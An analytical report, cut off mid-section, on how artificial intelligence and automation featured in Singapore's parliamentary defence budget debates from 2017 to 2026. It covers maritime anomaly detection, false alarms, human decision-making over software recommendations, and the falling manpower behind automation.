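# Artificial intelligence in Singapore's defence budget debates, 2017 to 2026

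## What the defence budget debate is and what its speeches disclose

Every year, in late February or early March, Singapore's Parliament sits as the Committee of Supply (COS) to debate and vote on each ministry's budget. In the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) debate, the minister tells Parliament what the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) will buy, build and reorganise. These plans have included artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, along with many things that a casual reader could mistake for AI, such as crewless patrol boats, self-loading guns and cloud computing. Ng Eng Hen gave the main speech every year from 2017 to 2025, and Chan Chun Sing gave it in 2026.

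MINDEF sets defence policy and runs the SAF, which consists of the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and, since 2022, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). Conscripts and former conscripts make up most of the force. Under national service, which began in 1967, young men serve for about two years as full-time national servicemen (NSFs) and then stay liable for call-up as NSmen. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, said the SAF can mobilise 250,000 NSmen. The speeches often mention two technical bodies, the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which buys and builds the SAF's systems, and DSO National Laboratories, which does defence research. Ng (2017), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, said there were about 5,000 defence engineers and scientists.

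### How the debate works

The process begins with the Budget Statement, a speech on the government's overall finances, and the estimates, a book that lists each ministry's planned spending. Members first debate the budget in general, then go through it ministry by ministry. To raise an issue with a ministry, a Member files a "cut", a notice proposing a token reduction in its budget. The reduction is a formality that gives the Member a few minutes to speak and the minister a question to answer. In *Acknowledgement to the Chair, Budget 2026*, her closing speech as Leader of the House, Rajah (2026) counted 425 cuts across all ministries, over six days and almost 55 hours. Parliament then passed the Supply Bill, which authorises the spending.

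Because Members file their cuts beforehand, ministers bring prepared speeches and often slides or printed charts. They name the Members they are answering and divide the replies among themselves. Ng (2022), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, opened by saying he would answer as many cuts as he could and the Senior Ministers of State, who rank below him, might answer others. A technology missing from the main speech may therefore appear in a shorter speech on the same day.

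The format also affects how much time AI gets, since a minister talks about Members' questions and the year's events. Ng (2021), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, gave AI a single sentence and dwelt on COVID-19 testing, a new biosafety laboratory and carbon emissions. This does not show that the SAF had lost interest in AI that year. The scrutiny is also friendly. According to Ng (2023), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Members of all parties had asked how MINDEF used its money, but none had pushed for less spending.

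### The budget and the rule behind it

For the first five years, Ng told the House how fast the defence budget would grow but did not give a total. In 2017 he said that it would grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year, enough at least to keep pace with inflation. Ng (2018), in *Speech Transcript by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, expected no spike over the next decade and said that defence took about 19 per cent of government spending, down from a peak of almost a third.

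The actual increases varied around the rule. Ng (2019), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, reported a rise of 4.8 per cent, due to certain projects and purchases maturing. Ng (2020), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, reported a rise of 3.2 per cent. In 2021 the budget rose by a double-digit percentage for the first time since 1998, mainly because pandemic delays had left MINDEF's spending about S$1.5 billion below plan the year before.

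Totals appear in the main speeches from 2022. Ng gave one in both 2024 and 2025 after a Member asked (*Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2024; *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2025). Chan gave none in 2026, so the last figure below comes from the Ministry of Finance's *The Revenue and Expenditure Estimates for the Financial Year 2026/2027* (2026).

| Date | Main speaker | Projected spending in the main speech | AI named in it? |
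|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2017 | Ng | No total; growth of 3–4% a year | Yes |
| 2 March 2018 | Ng | No total; growth of 3–4% a year | No |
| 1 March 2019 | Ng | No total; up 4.8% | No |
| 2 March 2020 | Ng | No total; up 3.2% | No |
| 1 March 2021 | Ng | No total; double-digit rise | Yes, once |
| 2 March 2022 | Ng | S$16.3 billion, up 6.5% | Yes, once |
| 24 February 2023 | Ng | Just under S$18 billion, up 5.6% | No |
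| 28 February 2024 | Ng | About S$20.2 billion, up 2.5% | Yes, once |
| 3 March 2025 | Ng | About S$23.4 billion, up 12.4% | Yes |
| 27 February 2026 | Chan | No total (estimates: S$24.93 billion, up 6.4%) | Yes |

The percentage increases that ministers announce differ from the year-on-year growth in the budget totals. The increases announced from 2023 to 2026 compound to about 29 per cent, yet the totals rise by 53 per cent, from S$16.3 billion to S$24.93 billion. This is because the official percentage compares the new projection with the revised figure for the current year, and MINDEF has tended to revise upwards. The Ministry of Finance's *Head J Ministry of Defence* (2025) gives the figures for two of those years. MINDEF spent S$19.37 billion in the 2023 financial year, against the "just under" S$18 billion that Ng had projected. For 2024 it raised its estimate from S$20.25 billion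 to S$20.85 billion, and the 12.4 per cent increase that Ng announced in 2025 is measured from the higher number, whereas the increase from the lower one is nearly 16 per cent.

Ng attributed much of this to projects that the pandemic had delayed and that MINDEF was still catching up on. Still, in 2022 he had expected growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year over the next five years, and the projections have since grown by about 11 per cent a year.

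The spending rule has also changed. In 2023 Ng still spoke of 3 to 4 per cent growth a year, and separately said that spending had settled at 3 to 4 per cent of GDP. In 2024 he dropped the growth rate and said that spending would stay within the range of 3 per cent of GDP over the next decade, barring conflicts and wars, which he repeated in 2025. In 2026 Chan mostly restated this position as a growth rate, saying that he expected growth in defence spending to keep pace with GDP, barring major shocks, and that the government was prepared to spend more if the need arose.

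The two rules lead to quite different budgets over time. A budget that only matches inflation buys the same amount each year, so it shrinks as a share of GDP when the economy grows. Something similar had already happened. Ng told the House in 2024 that defence spending had fallen from 5 per cent of GDP to about 3 per cent in two decades, mainly because GDP had grown faster. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, a budget that starts at 3 per cent of GDP slips to about 2.2 per cent in ten years under the old rule, whereas under the new rule it stays at 3 per cent and buys about a third more after ten years.

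### What counts as artificial intelligence

The last column of the table is less informative than it looks, because none of the main speeches defines AI and the ministers use the word alongside several overlapping terms.

In this report, AI means software that recognises, predicts or answers, usually after learning from data, in tasks where a programmer could not easily have written out every step. Automation is older and broader. It means using a machine of any kind, including a hydraulic one, to do a task that a person used to do. An unmanned platform is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. Digitalisation is the move of records, services and communications onto software and networks. It includes the "Digital Factory" that Ng described in 2021, where MINDEF's staff design and test software together, and the ministry's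 move to cloud computing.

Unmanned platforms are hard to classify because the word "unmanned" does not show whether there is AI aboard. In 2017 Ng insisted that the Navy's unmanned surface vessels, which navigate and avoid collisions by themselves, were autonomous and not remote-controlled. In 2026 Chan told Members that he had always thought "remotely piloted platforms" the better term, since unmanned platforms still need manpower, only of different types. Both may be right about different machines, because the term covers both a small drone controlled by a soldier and a boat that steers itself through a shipping lane.

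The Army's new howitzer is automated, but Ng did not claim that it uses AI. He said in 2019 that it would need three men instead of nine, and in 2024 that it loads itself, which a mechanical loader can do without AI.

In the 2018 debate, Second Minister for Defence Ong Ye Kung described "NS Buddy" as an AI-enabled chatbot, then on trial, that servicemen could question at any hour (Ong, 2018, *Speech Transcript by Second Minister for Defence Mr Ong Ye Kung*). His example was the question "What is BTP?" The chatbot would explain that the letters stand for Basic Train-fire Package, present the facts, and then advise the soldier to aim properly and not be a "bobo shooter" (Army slang for a bad shot). In the next phase of the trial, MINDEF would expand the chatbot's content and add more SAF vocabulary.

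A program of this kind may use a learned model to work out which question the soldier is asking, but the rest of Ong's description would fit a large glossary. He gave no figures for how many servicemen used the program or how often it answered correctly. In the same speech he mentioned facial recognition, at naval bases and in a trial at the centre that processes new conscripts. He called the question-answering program AI but did not use the term for facial recognition, which is the clearer example of software that learns from data.

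The reverse problem arises with software that flags unusual ships. In 2017 Ng described a program with "Artificial Intelligence embedded" that learns what is normal for each vessel and flags departures from it. In 2018 he did not use the word AI at all, but he described much the same job when he told the House that the Navy was gathering data from many agencies to build "better algorithms to detect anomalies" at sea.

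This is why the press could report the 2018 debate as a story about AI although the main speech does not mention it. MINDEF's *Committee of Supply Debate 2018* (2018), the ministry's web summary, lists AI first among the technologies the SAF will harness and mentions the NS Buddy trial. OpenGov Asia, a trade publication that drew on a MINDEF fact sheet, reported that the Air Force and the Navy were using data analytics, AI and robotics. Abas's *Singapore Pushing For More New Tech, Automation*, in Aviation Week, instead covered drones, unmanned vessels and watch towers for a military short of people, which is closer to what Ng had said.

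A "yes" in the table can also rest on little material. Chan named AI twice in 2026, once in discussing cheap commercial drones that people now combine with it, and once in discussing the threats that AI and cyber tools pose to almost every country. He described none of the SAF's own AI projects in that speech. On this evidence, at least in the main speeches, 2018 is more useful than 2026 for learning about the SAF's use of AI.

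### What MINDEF withholds

The estimates do little to fill the gaps. Of the S$24.93 billion for 2026, the Ministry of Finance puts S$23.27 billion, or 93 per cent, in one line called "Military Expenditure", and the whole budget in a single programme. The programme details annex has two pages for defence and 34 for education. Its performance indicators for MINDEF cover call-up exercises, turnout, public attitudes and foreign partnerships, but not technology. The estimates therefore do not show how much the SAF spends on AI. The only sum attached to AI in the ten main speeches is a seed grant of S$45 million a year, which Ng announced in 2017, shared between two new laboratories, one for robotics and one for AI and data analytics.

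MINDEF deliberately publishes little about what it spends on equipment. In 2023 Gerald Giam, an opposition Member, asked how the ministry ensures prudence and accountability when it discloses so little. Ng answered that the price of a plane or a submarine indicates what it can do. He argued that even an aggregate figure for acquisitions would reveal too much, because someone who collected it over several years could guess what the money was buying.

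Ng cited audits instead of giving figures. The Auditor-General's Office is independent of MINDEF and chooses what to examine, and MINDEF must show it the detailed processes, including those for weapons platforms. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then ask for more information. Ng also pointed to internal controls, such as reference cost ranges that spending must stay within and senior committees that oversee large projects. He conceded there was "a necessary trade-off between accountability and full transparency".

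He had described purchasing in 2020. Most MINDEF contracts go to open tender. For classified needs, the ministry clears several companies in advance so they can bid against one another. Where only one vendor can do the work, DSTA estimates the cost itself and reviews any bid too far above or below that figure, because a very low bid may mean the vendor cannot deliver.

These checks seem reasonable as protection against waste and irregular payments, but they are weaker as evidence about technology. The one audit finding Ng cited in 2023 concerned errors in staff benefit allowances, which MINDEF had since recovered. An auditor can establish that the ministry bought software properly and at a fair price without the public learning what the software does or how often it is wrong.

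In 2026 Chan said more bluntly that the SAF does not disclose every capability it develops or deploys. He listed "classified" capabilities as one of the four kinds it is building, alongside conventional, cheap asymmetric and cyber capabilities. He said some classified projects that he and his SAF colleagues had discussed in 2000 were only now coming to fruition. The SAF would announce its acquisitions "at a time of our choosing, when such disclosures are operationally useful". A minister's silence about some use of AI is therefore very weak evidence that the SAF lacks it. The policy also affects what ministers do announce, because deterrence is part of the SAF's mission and potential aggressors can read the speeches.

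## AI for making sense of sensor and intelligence data

MINDEF uses "sense-making" to mean combining data from many sources into one picture and picking out what needs attention. Ng gave Parliament his most detailed example in 2017, describing how the Singapore Maritime Crisis Centre monitors merchant ships. The centre works from Changi Naval Base, with staff from the Navy, the Police Coast Guard, the port authority, immigration and customs.

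### The ship signatures

Ng said that about 1,500 commercial ships sail Singapore's waters each day. The centre's software combines many sources, including social media, into a profile of each ship, which Ng called a "signature", and looks for departures from it. Ng said this method detected a possible supporter of the Islamic State group (ISIS) aboard a tanker in 2015, and that the authorities barred the person from coming ashore.

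Ng did not say what looked wrong about the tanker, and it may not have been the ship's movements. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2018) on the Navy's technology projects says the centre studies a vessel's voyage and its crew's "pattern of life". Most of the cases made public are about crew. A press report in *Constant Eye Out to Keep Singapore Safe* (2014), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes a seafarer with links to the militant group Jemaah Islamiah, whom the authorities were watching before he arrived in June 2013. An RSIS commentary (2014) mentions a man listed as crew on two ships due on the same day. Koh's *National agencies tackle terror threats in maritime exercise* (2021) reports that the centre flagged a chemical tanker in 2019, and that checks found a crew member who supported radical Islam on social media.

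A simple program can find the same man on two crew lists without AI if the names match, but often they do not. In DSTA's *A Smarter System for Safer Seas* (2021), an engineer who helped build the centre's newer system explained that ships report their voyage, crew and cargo separately to different agencies, with misspellings and gaps. The system uses "entity resolution" to identify slightly different records that belong together and merge them, so that the later analysis has reliable data. It looks for anomalies with both machine learning and fixed rules. Mahmud (2021), in *Singapore developing improved system to detect maritime threats*, gave two examples of warning signs: a ship that goes far off course, and a crew that has not sent in its documents.

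Development of this newer system began only in late 2016, so it could not have found the suspect on the tanker in 2015. DSTA wrote that operators of the earlier version keyed in data and then screened it manually, whereas Mahmud described only some of the data entry and analysis as manual. An engineer on the older system told the SAF's magazine PIONEER, in *Innovation with a mission* (2017), that it linked related information automatically. So in 2015 people probably still did much of the work of spotting suspicious information, though the software did much of the linking. Ng's description of this as an "AI-embedded method" is defensible but slightly overstates the software's role.

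### False alarms

Ng compared the tanker case to finding a needle in a haystack. When real threats are that rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent ships (an assumed rate, since Ng gave none), 1,500 ships a day would produce about 15 false alerts a day, or about 5,500 a year. If a real threat turned up once a month and the software never missed it, about one alert in 450 would be real. For real alerts to be as common as false ones, the software could wrongly flag only one ship in 45,000.

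The assumed rate is not far from the one published figure, an average of 10 "anomalies" a day in the 2014 press report. Official counts of daily traffic vary. Ng said 1,500 ships, and nearly four months later MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2017) on maritime security said "close to a thousand". Ten anomalies a day would be between 0.7 and 1 per cent of the traffic. The comparison is rough, because the system also scanned international waters, and the 10 may be what remained after staff had dismissed weaker alerts.

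The workload from 15 alerts a day depends on how long each one takes to check. Colonel Desmond Low, the director of the centre's sense-making group, told Mahmud that the new system cut the time for assessing one ship from a few hours to minutes. If "a few" means three, 15 alerts would have taken 45 hours of work a day, or nearly six eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, they would take two and a half hours. The same staff could then check many more weakly suspicious ships, which may matter more than any improvement in detection. But neither Ng in 2017 nor Low in 2021 said how many people check the alerts.

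A faster system is not necessarily more accurate. Judging its accuracy would require knowing how many flagged ships were harmless and how many dangerous ships it missed. The second number is hard to get because the authorities cannot search every ship the software did not flag.

A less famous case is better evidence than the tanker, because a search confirmed that something was wrong. According to MINDEF's account of maritime security, the centre flagged a merchant vessel on 9 December 2016, the coast guard boarded it and found contraband, and the authorities later arrested a crew member. In the tanker case, Ng spoke only of a "possible" ISIS supporter, and keeping the person on board did not test that suspicion. If the software and staff had been mistaken, the sailor would still have been denied shore leave, and Parliament could have heard the same account.

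DSTA treats false alarms as a problem in its related work on defending ships against drones. In an interview with Shephard, *DSTA collaborates with Leonardo, Thales and Safran for naval C-UAS*, its chief executive said the agency was developing algorithms with the French company Thales to reduce false radar alarms, which would reduce operators' workload.

### The two laboratories of 2017

In the same speech, Ng announced two labs, one at DSTA for AI and data analytics and one at DSO for robotics. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2017) on defence technology gave an example project for each. DSTA's engineers would combine data from several agencies' cameras and ground sensors to detect possible threats and help counter-terrorism operations. This was much the same idea as the ship system, but on land. DSO's lab, due to open in April 2017, would work on making ground vehicles and drones operate as a team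 "without heavy reliance on human operators".

GovInsider's *Singapore sets up defence AI lab* reports that the AI lab and the robotics lab get S$45 million a year each, or S$90 million in all. But the minister, Ng, said that "these two new labs" would get "a seed grant of $45 million annually as a start", which most naturally means one grant for both. He did not say how the labs would split it or how many years it would run.

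His reason for the grant was that the SAF could not easily buy such software commercially and would have to invest to get started.

### The idea in later debates

In 2018 the Navy wanted pooled data and better algorithms, and Ng said that cameras with smart sensors should also do some of the surveillance. According to MINDEF's account of the Navy's projects that year, DSTA and DSO were helping the Navy develop software that would classify vessels on video and flag unusual ones, so that fewer people had to scan screens. Rahmat's *DSTA, Singapore navy develop AI-powered vessel-classifying tool* describes a system of this kind that combines camera images with the identification signals that ships broadcast.

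The crisis centre had also studied past smuggling incidents to learn which types of vessel were more often involved, and the coast guard used the results to choose which boats to inspect. This is sensible, but a coast guard that inspects mainly the suspected types will find most of its smuggling there, so the new data will seem to confirm the profile even if smugglers have moved to other boats. MINDEF did not say whether the coast guard also inspects some vessels at random, which would be one way to detect such a shift.

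The Army reorganised around a similar idea. Ng told the House in 2021 that it had inaugurated Headquarters Sense & Strike the previous November, putting Army intelligence and the artillery together under its 6th Division so that it could "See Better" and "Shoot Faster" with less manpower. Ng did not describe it as an AI project, and MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the new headquarters does not mention AI. The formation was still working on combining the two in April 2026, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong watched a display of its work and was briefed on its drones (Jong, 2026, *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong observes SAF's sense-strike integrated capabilities*).

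Exercise Forging Sabre, held in September 2021, shows more clearly what AI might do between sensing and striking. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the exercise's command system describes software that takes in sensor data and shows commanders, in real time, where the enemy is and which of their own weapons are available. It recommends which weapon to use against which target and rates the options on measures such as timeliness and survivability. If an unexpected target appears, commanders can redirect a weapon that is already on another mission. The software does much more than the ship system, which shows people where to look but does not recommend an attack.

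MINDEF's *Committee of Supply Debate 2022* (2022) announced an Enterprise Safety Information System for training safety, which MINDEF described as data analytics rather than AI. The system would pool safety data from across the SAF and flag areas of concern, with the aim of predicting accidents. It was due to be ready for use by 2023. A new research centre would also work on identifying, in real time, soldiers at risk of heat injury.

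In a May 2025 interview outside Parliament, Ng argued that military training suits machine learning because unit after unit goes through the same drill, and each adds data (Baharudin, *SAF looking to AI to reduce training risks, says Ng Eng Hen*). A model might learn the patterns that come before a lapse and flag them, or even intervene if soldiers strayed outside safe limits. The technology still needed testing, he said, and would complement human supervision.

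Repeated drills produce plenty of data about drills that went well, but very little about serious accidents. A model would therefore have to learn mostly from minor lapses and near misses, and would raise many false alarms, as with the ships. That may be acceptable on a firing range, because saving a soldier's life matters far more than avoiding a few minutes' delay, but commanders who have to stop too often may begin to ignore the warnings.

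On the schedule Koh reported, the centre's new maritime system should have been in full use by 2024. Yet in that year's speech Ng named AI only near the end, after talking about chatbots for personnel questions and facial recognition at camp gates. He expected facial recognition to become the norm in peacetime but said there might be "issues" during war and periods of tension. He said the SAF would apply AI "judiciously".

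In 2025, Ng said army commanders could draw on a common picture of the battlefield built from the feeds of various drones. He did not say whether software picks out the targets in that picture or soldiers do it by eye, so this may or may not be a use of AI.

Ng did use the word for the AI Grand Challenge, a research competition that MINDEF's Future Systems and Technology Directorate and DSO launched with the national programme AI Singapore. It had funded five teams on two themes, "Robust AI" and "AI for Materials Discovery". Robustness usually means that a model keeps working when its data are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. This matters for a system that uses ship signatures, because a smuggler who knows which patterns the software classifies as normal can try to imitate them. Ng did not report any results, but he hoped that the SAF could in time "harvest good ideas".

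Ng's best example of sense-making that year came from Ukraine. An AI company, which he did not name, had modified its commercial voice transcription software to process intercepted Russian communications and automatically highlight key information for the Ukrainian forces. This is useful because an army can record far more radio traffic than its linguists can listen to. Ng again gave no error rate, although a misheard place name could lead forces to shell the wrong village.

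To make similar use of civilian products, the SAF had set up technology adaptation teams of combatants and engineers to apply new technology to problems in the field. In a test at Exercise Wallaby in Australia, the teams extended the range of communications by fitting a drone with a 5G base station, which is useful but does not need AI. In 2025 Ng wanted soldiers and engineers to adapt commercial technology quickly, whereas in 2017 he had justified the new labs by saying that the SAF could not easily buy the software it needed.

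### Who decides after the software has flagged something

For the ships, Mahmud's report makes it fairly clear that people choose the response. The software shows a pop-up on the centre's map, staff look at the data that triggered it, and the agencies, which all see the same picture, decide what to do.

Ng's 2018 remark fits this division of labour. He said that the Navy did not need "so much man-in-the-loop" to say that one vessel was behaving differently from others. The term "man-in-the-loop", common in arguments about weapons that select their own targets, refers to a person who must take part in a process before it can go on. Ng was talking about noticing odd ships, not boarding them or firing at them. But noticing is still part of the decision, because if the software misses a ship and fewer people are watching the screens, someone is less likely to look at it.

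Commanders also make the decisions in the Forging Sabre system, but they choose from solutions the software proposes. MINDEF presented the system as a way to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, which may leave officers less time to question the identification. A commander who approves nearly every recommendation within seconds is formally in charge but adds little protection against errors, and MINDEF gave no figures for how often commanders reject the software's proposals.

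The government has published principles on military AI, though it did so outside the budget debate. Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, told a technology summit that October that MINDEF had adopted preliminary principles under which AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Singapore spelled them out in a later submission to the United Nations:

- **Responsible:** AI systems must have well-defined uses, and both developers and users are responsible for the outcomes.
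- **Reliable:** developers should test systems to a level that suits the intended use, and design them for consistent output and little unintended bias.
- **Robust:** designers should allow for cyberattacks and attempts to fool the AI, and document development well enough to help explain what the system does.
- **Safe:** systems should be safe for the people and equipment around them as well as for the platform that carries them.

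None of these principles requires a person to approve an attack, or any other action, before it happens. Someone can be responsible for an outcome without having had the chance to prevent it. The principles also don't specify what level of testing is appropriate for a program that flags ships or for one that recommends strikes. GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* reported that DSTA was developing ways to verify and validate autonomous systems that use AI.

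In February 2025, less than three weeks before his last budget speech, Ng spoke more directly about the pace of adoption than he did in Parliament. He said MINDEF's assumption about AI in military operations had been "not if, but how quickly, and how large a role" (Ng (2025), in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). He listed Singapore's principles and the international declarations it had endorsed, but said it was still unclear whether countries could reach a global consensus even on civilian uses.

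A year later Chan told Parliament that many AI and cyber technologies "are being militarised and deployed faster than norms can be developed". He was answering a question about new defence partners, and offered the lack of norms as a reason for like-minded countries to work together. He did not say that the SAF would wait for the norms before deploying AI, or which decisions it would always leave to a person. His remark therefore does not show that ministers had grown more cautious about taking people out of the loop since 2018, when Ng was explaining how the Navy could watch a crowded strait with fewer sailors.

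## Fewer servicemen as the reason for automation and unmanned systems

The Navy wanted software to watch the strait with fewer sailors because the SAF as a whole expects to have fewer people. Over several debates, the ministers argued roughly as follows:

1. Smaller birth cohorts will cut the SAF's supply of manpower by a third after 2030.
2. More money cannot replace the missing people.
3. Machines can do part of their work.
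4. The SAF must therefore automate.

No minister set out all four steps in one speech. In 2019, Ng said that MINDEF had designed the SAF of 2030 and beyond to work with one-third less manpower. He did not give the cause in that passage, but a year earlier Ong had named falling cohort sizes as one of the SAF's two key challenges, along with newer threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. Ng made the point about money in the same 2018 debate, saying that even if Parliament offered more funds in exchange for manpower, "We just don't have the manpower".

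More defence spending cannot increase the number of 18-year-olds. It could persuade more conscripts to stay on as regulars, but civilian employers would lose those workers. Chan said in 2026 that a country as small as Singapore could never rely on regulars and volunteers alone.

The SAF could respond to having fewer servicemen in other ways, so the shortage does not strictly require automation. In 2018 a Member mentioned men in their sixties, and Ng ruled out using them. In 2026 another Member asked whether national service should take in new citizens, and Chan talked about expanding volunteering instead. The SAF could also keep conscripts for longer or give up some of its tasks, though both have obvious drawbacks. Automation is attractive partly because these alternatives are unpopular or would make little difference.

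### What the enlistment figures show

In February 2026, Kenneth Tiong, a Member of Parliament, asked how many men had enlisted in each of the last ten years. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026) gave five-year averages instead, because the numbers vary from year to year. The SAF took in an average of 19,100 conscripts a year from 2016 to 2020 and 17,300 a year from 2021 to 2025, a fall of about 9 per cent. The combined intake of the police and the civil defence force, which also use conscripts, fell from 4,300 to 4,000 a year, so the SAF was not losing men to them.

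The decline in intake began well before 2030. When a Member said in 2024 that cohorts "will be coming down", Ng replied that they already had. But the intake has fallen by only 9 per cent, and if it keeps falling at the same rate, it will not be a third below its 2016–2020 average until about 2038.

That loosely fits "after 2030", but Ng did not say which year he was measuring from. A one-third cut would leave 12,700 conscripts a year if measured from the earlier average, or 11,500 if measured from the later one. He also did not say whether "manpower supply" meant new conscripts or the whole force. The 250,000 NSmen come from many cohorts, so their number will fall later and more slowly than the yearly intake.

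*Singapore’s fertility rate sinks to new low of 0.87* (The Star, 2026) reports about 27,500 resident births in 2025, the lowest number on record. If slightly over half of these babies are boys, about 14,000 young men will reach enlistment age in the mid-2040s, before accounting for migration and medical exemptions. That is a third fewer than the 21,300 who enlisted each year across all three services in 2021–2025, and 40 per cent fewer than the yearly number in the five years before.

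Most of the recent fall in fertility has not yet affected enlistment in the SAF. According to People Matters (2026), the fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman a decade ago to 0.97 in 2024 and then to 0.87. Boys born when the rate was 1.24 will enlist in the mid-2030s, and the smaller cohorts will follow. A one-third cut is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for the 2030s, but a force designed for it may need more servicemen than are available in the 2040s.

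### The promised savings

The ministers gave four figures for how many people machines could save:

| System | Promised saving | How it saves people |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned watch towers at Jurong Island (2018) | Up to a third fewer soldiers | Towers keep watch at all hours in place of soldiers |
| Naval base security (2018) | 70% fewer security personnel | Biometric checks, facial recognition, automated threat analysis |
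| New howitzer (2019) | Crew of three instead of nine | The gun loads itself |
| Multi-Role Combat Vessel (2019) | About half the crew of a modern frigate | Automation of many functions, including maintenance |

Only the manpower reductions at the naval bases clearly depend on software usually called AI. The other reductions may come mostly from cameras, hydraulics and a ship designed for a small crew.

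The percentages are hard to convert into numbers of soldiers, because the ministers did not say how many soldiers guard Jurong Island or how many howitzers the Army will have. The howitzer figure also changed. Cutting a crew from nine to three reduces manpower by two-thirds, but in 2024 Ng said the new guns needed 60 per cent less manpower, which would reduce a crew of nine to between three and four. He may have been including soldiers outside the gun crew.

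A bigger problem with the warship figure is that Ng compared the new ship's crew with a frigate's, although he said in the same speech that the new ships would replace the Navy's ageing missile corvettes. The change in the number of sailors depends on the size of a corvette's crew, which he did not give. The new ships are larger than the corvettes and have about three times the range, so the Navy may gain a great deal of capability per sailor without freeing many sailors.

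Even if every figure is right, the savings apply only to some jobs. Suppose a unit has 90 posts but only 60 people. If automation cuts 30 of those posts by two-thirds, as with the howitzer, the unit still has 70 posts to fill and is 10 people short.

The overall saving in manpower is the share of posts that the machines affect multiplied by the saving in those posts. To cut the force by a third, the SAF would need savings like the howitzer's in half of its posts, or like the warship's in two-thirds of them. Savings like those from the watch towers would have to reach every post, including those of cooks and clerks. If the new machines need five extra technicians, the unit in the example is 15 people short.

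Ministers also described projects without saying how much manpower they would save. In 2018 Ng said the Air Force was running trials for a "smart" air base, where drones would inspect damaged runways and sensors would help check aircraft before and after flights. In 2021 he said cloud computing would reduce the need for manpower, and in 2022 he said the Navy would replace its minehunting ships with a fully unmanned system from 2027. The combined manpower savings may be large, but nobody outside MINDEF can calculate them.

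Automation also has to save manpower before the number of servicemen falls. In 2019, Ng expected the Navy to receive its first Multi-Role Combat Vessel around 2025 and the last by 2030. In March 2025, he said the Navy would launch the first one later that year. The programme had slipped, because a launched ship still needs fitting out and sea trials before the Navy can receive it.

### Using the same people differently

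Machines also change who can do a job. In 2018 Ong said that people who run autonomous systems from a control room are in combat even though they are not exerting themselves. He said technology had also made the work of combat engineers and security troopers less physically demanding. Since 2017, the SAF had put more than 600 servicemen into vocations once closed to them.

In 2019, Ng linked modern systems to the manpower shortage. The SAF gives each serviceman a Physical Employment Standard (PES), a medical grade that limits which jobs he can do. Ng said NSmen below the top two grades, A and B, could operate modern systems, so the SAF could make fuller use of the people it had.

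In 2021 he gave a different reason, saying that redesigned jobs would let more servicemen contribute, but that "this has less to do with our manpower constraints" than with the wider range of things they could do. He called the division into combat-fit and non-combat-fit outdated for work such as operating unmanned vessels. Malay Mail (2021) reported that Senior Minister of State Heng Chee How made a similar argument in Parliament the same day, saying that some medical exclusions might no longer be so relevant, especially with the latest technology.

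Ng's remark has some merit, but it probably understates the role of manpower. A conscript with a bad knee benefits from a more useful job whatever the birth rate is, and many conscripts seem to want one. According to MINDEF's fact sheet on the new medical system, three out of four of pre-enlistees' appeals about their PES grade in 2025 asked for a higher one. But Ong had presented the review of vocations as a way to do more with fewer servicemen, and in 2022 Ng himself introduced the next changes as a way "to optimise our precious manpower resource".

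One of those changes was the functional assessment, which tests whether someone can do a particular job. A recruit with an old knee injury might fall short of a general standard but still be able to drive a truck safely. MINDEF tried the assessments with transport operators, then began using them for pre-enlistees with selected orthopaedic conditions. The SAF also redesigned 1,000 jobs so that more servicemen could do them.

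In 2026 Chan told Parliament that MINDEF would review the medical classification system itself, so that it looked at what servicemen can do and not mainly at what they cannot. This continued older work, since according to Pioneer a committee had been reviewing the system since 2020. MINDEF announced the result in April. Instead of one broad PES grade, each man will get a list of the specific activities that his condition rules out. The list also decides his basic training:

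- **No training exemptions:** 17 weeks of full training, or nine for those who pass a fitness test beforehand, and eligibility for every vocation.
- **One or more exemptions:** nine weeks of adjusted training, and eligibility for support vocations and some combat ones.
- **Multiple or significant exemptions:** nine weeks of basic soldiering, and eligibility mostly for support vocations.

The new system applies to men who enlist in the SAF from October 2027. Devaraj (2026), in *Check-ups begin for NS pre-enlistees under refreshed medical classification system*, reported on the first medical examinations in June 2026. Chan said the long wait was needed to make sure that the changes did not put servicemen at risk (MINDEF, *Medical Classification System Refreshed to Better Deploy National Servicemen*, 2026). This seems a fair reason, because a man could be injured if the new system fails to give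 him an exemption he needs, whereas wrong exemptions under the old system wasted men's abilities.

A Member, Yip Hon Weng, then asked whether the new system was meant to keep combat units staffed as births fell. In his written reply of 6 May 2026, Chan called it part of broader efforts to make the best use of servicemen, without answering yes or no. He added that the SAF had adopted technology and new ways of operating with present and future manpower in mind.

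MINDEF expects the reclassification to open more roles to about 1,200 servicemen a year, including those in the police and civil defence. They make up about 6 per cent of the recent yearly intake, but they would have enlisted anyway. The reclassification can therefore fix a mismatch between people and posts, but it does not add servicemen.

In the unit with 60 people and 70 posts, suppose that 20 people may do only desk work and just 10 posts are desk jobs. Ten people then have no suitable post, and 20 posts stay empty. If a more precise medical assessment shows that those ten can safely do other jobs, the number of empty posts falls to 10. It cannot fall further, because everyone now has a post.

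### Autonomous boats and remote pilots

Ng called the boats "autonomous", and in 2024 "fully autonomous", while Chan referred to "remotely piloted platforms". The difference matters for the manpower argument because it affects how many people the machines still need.

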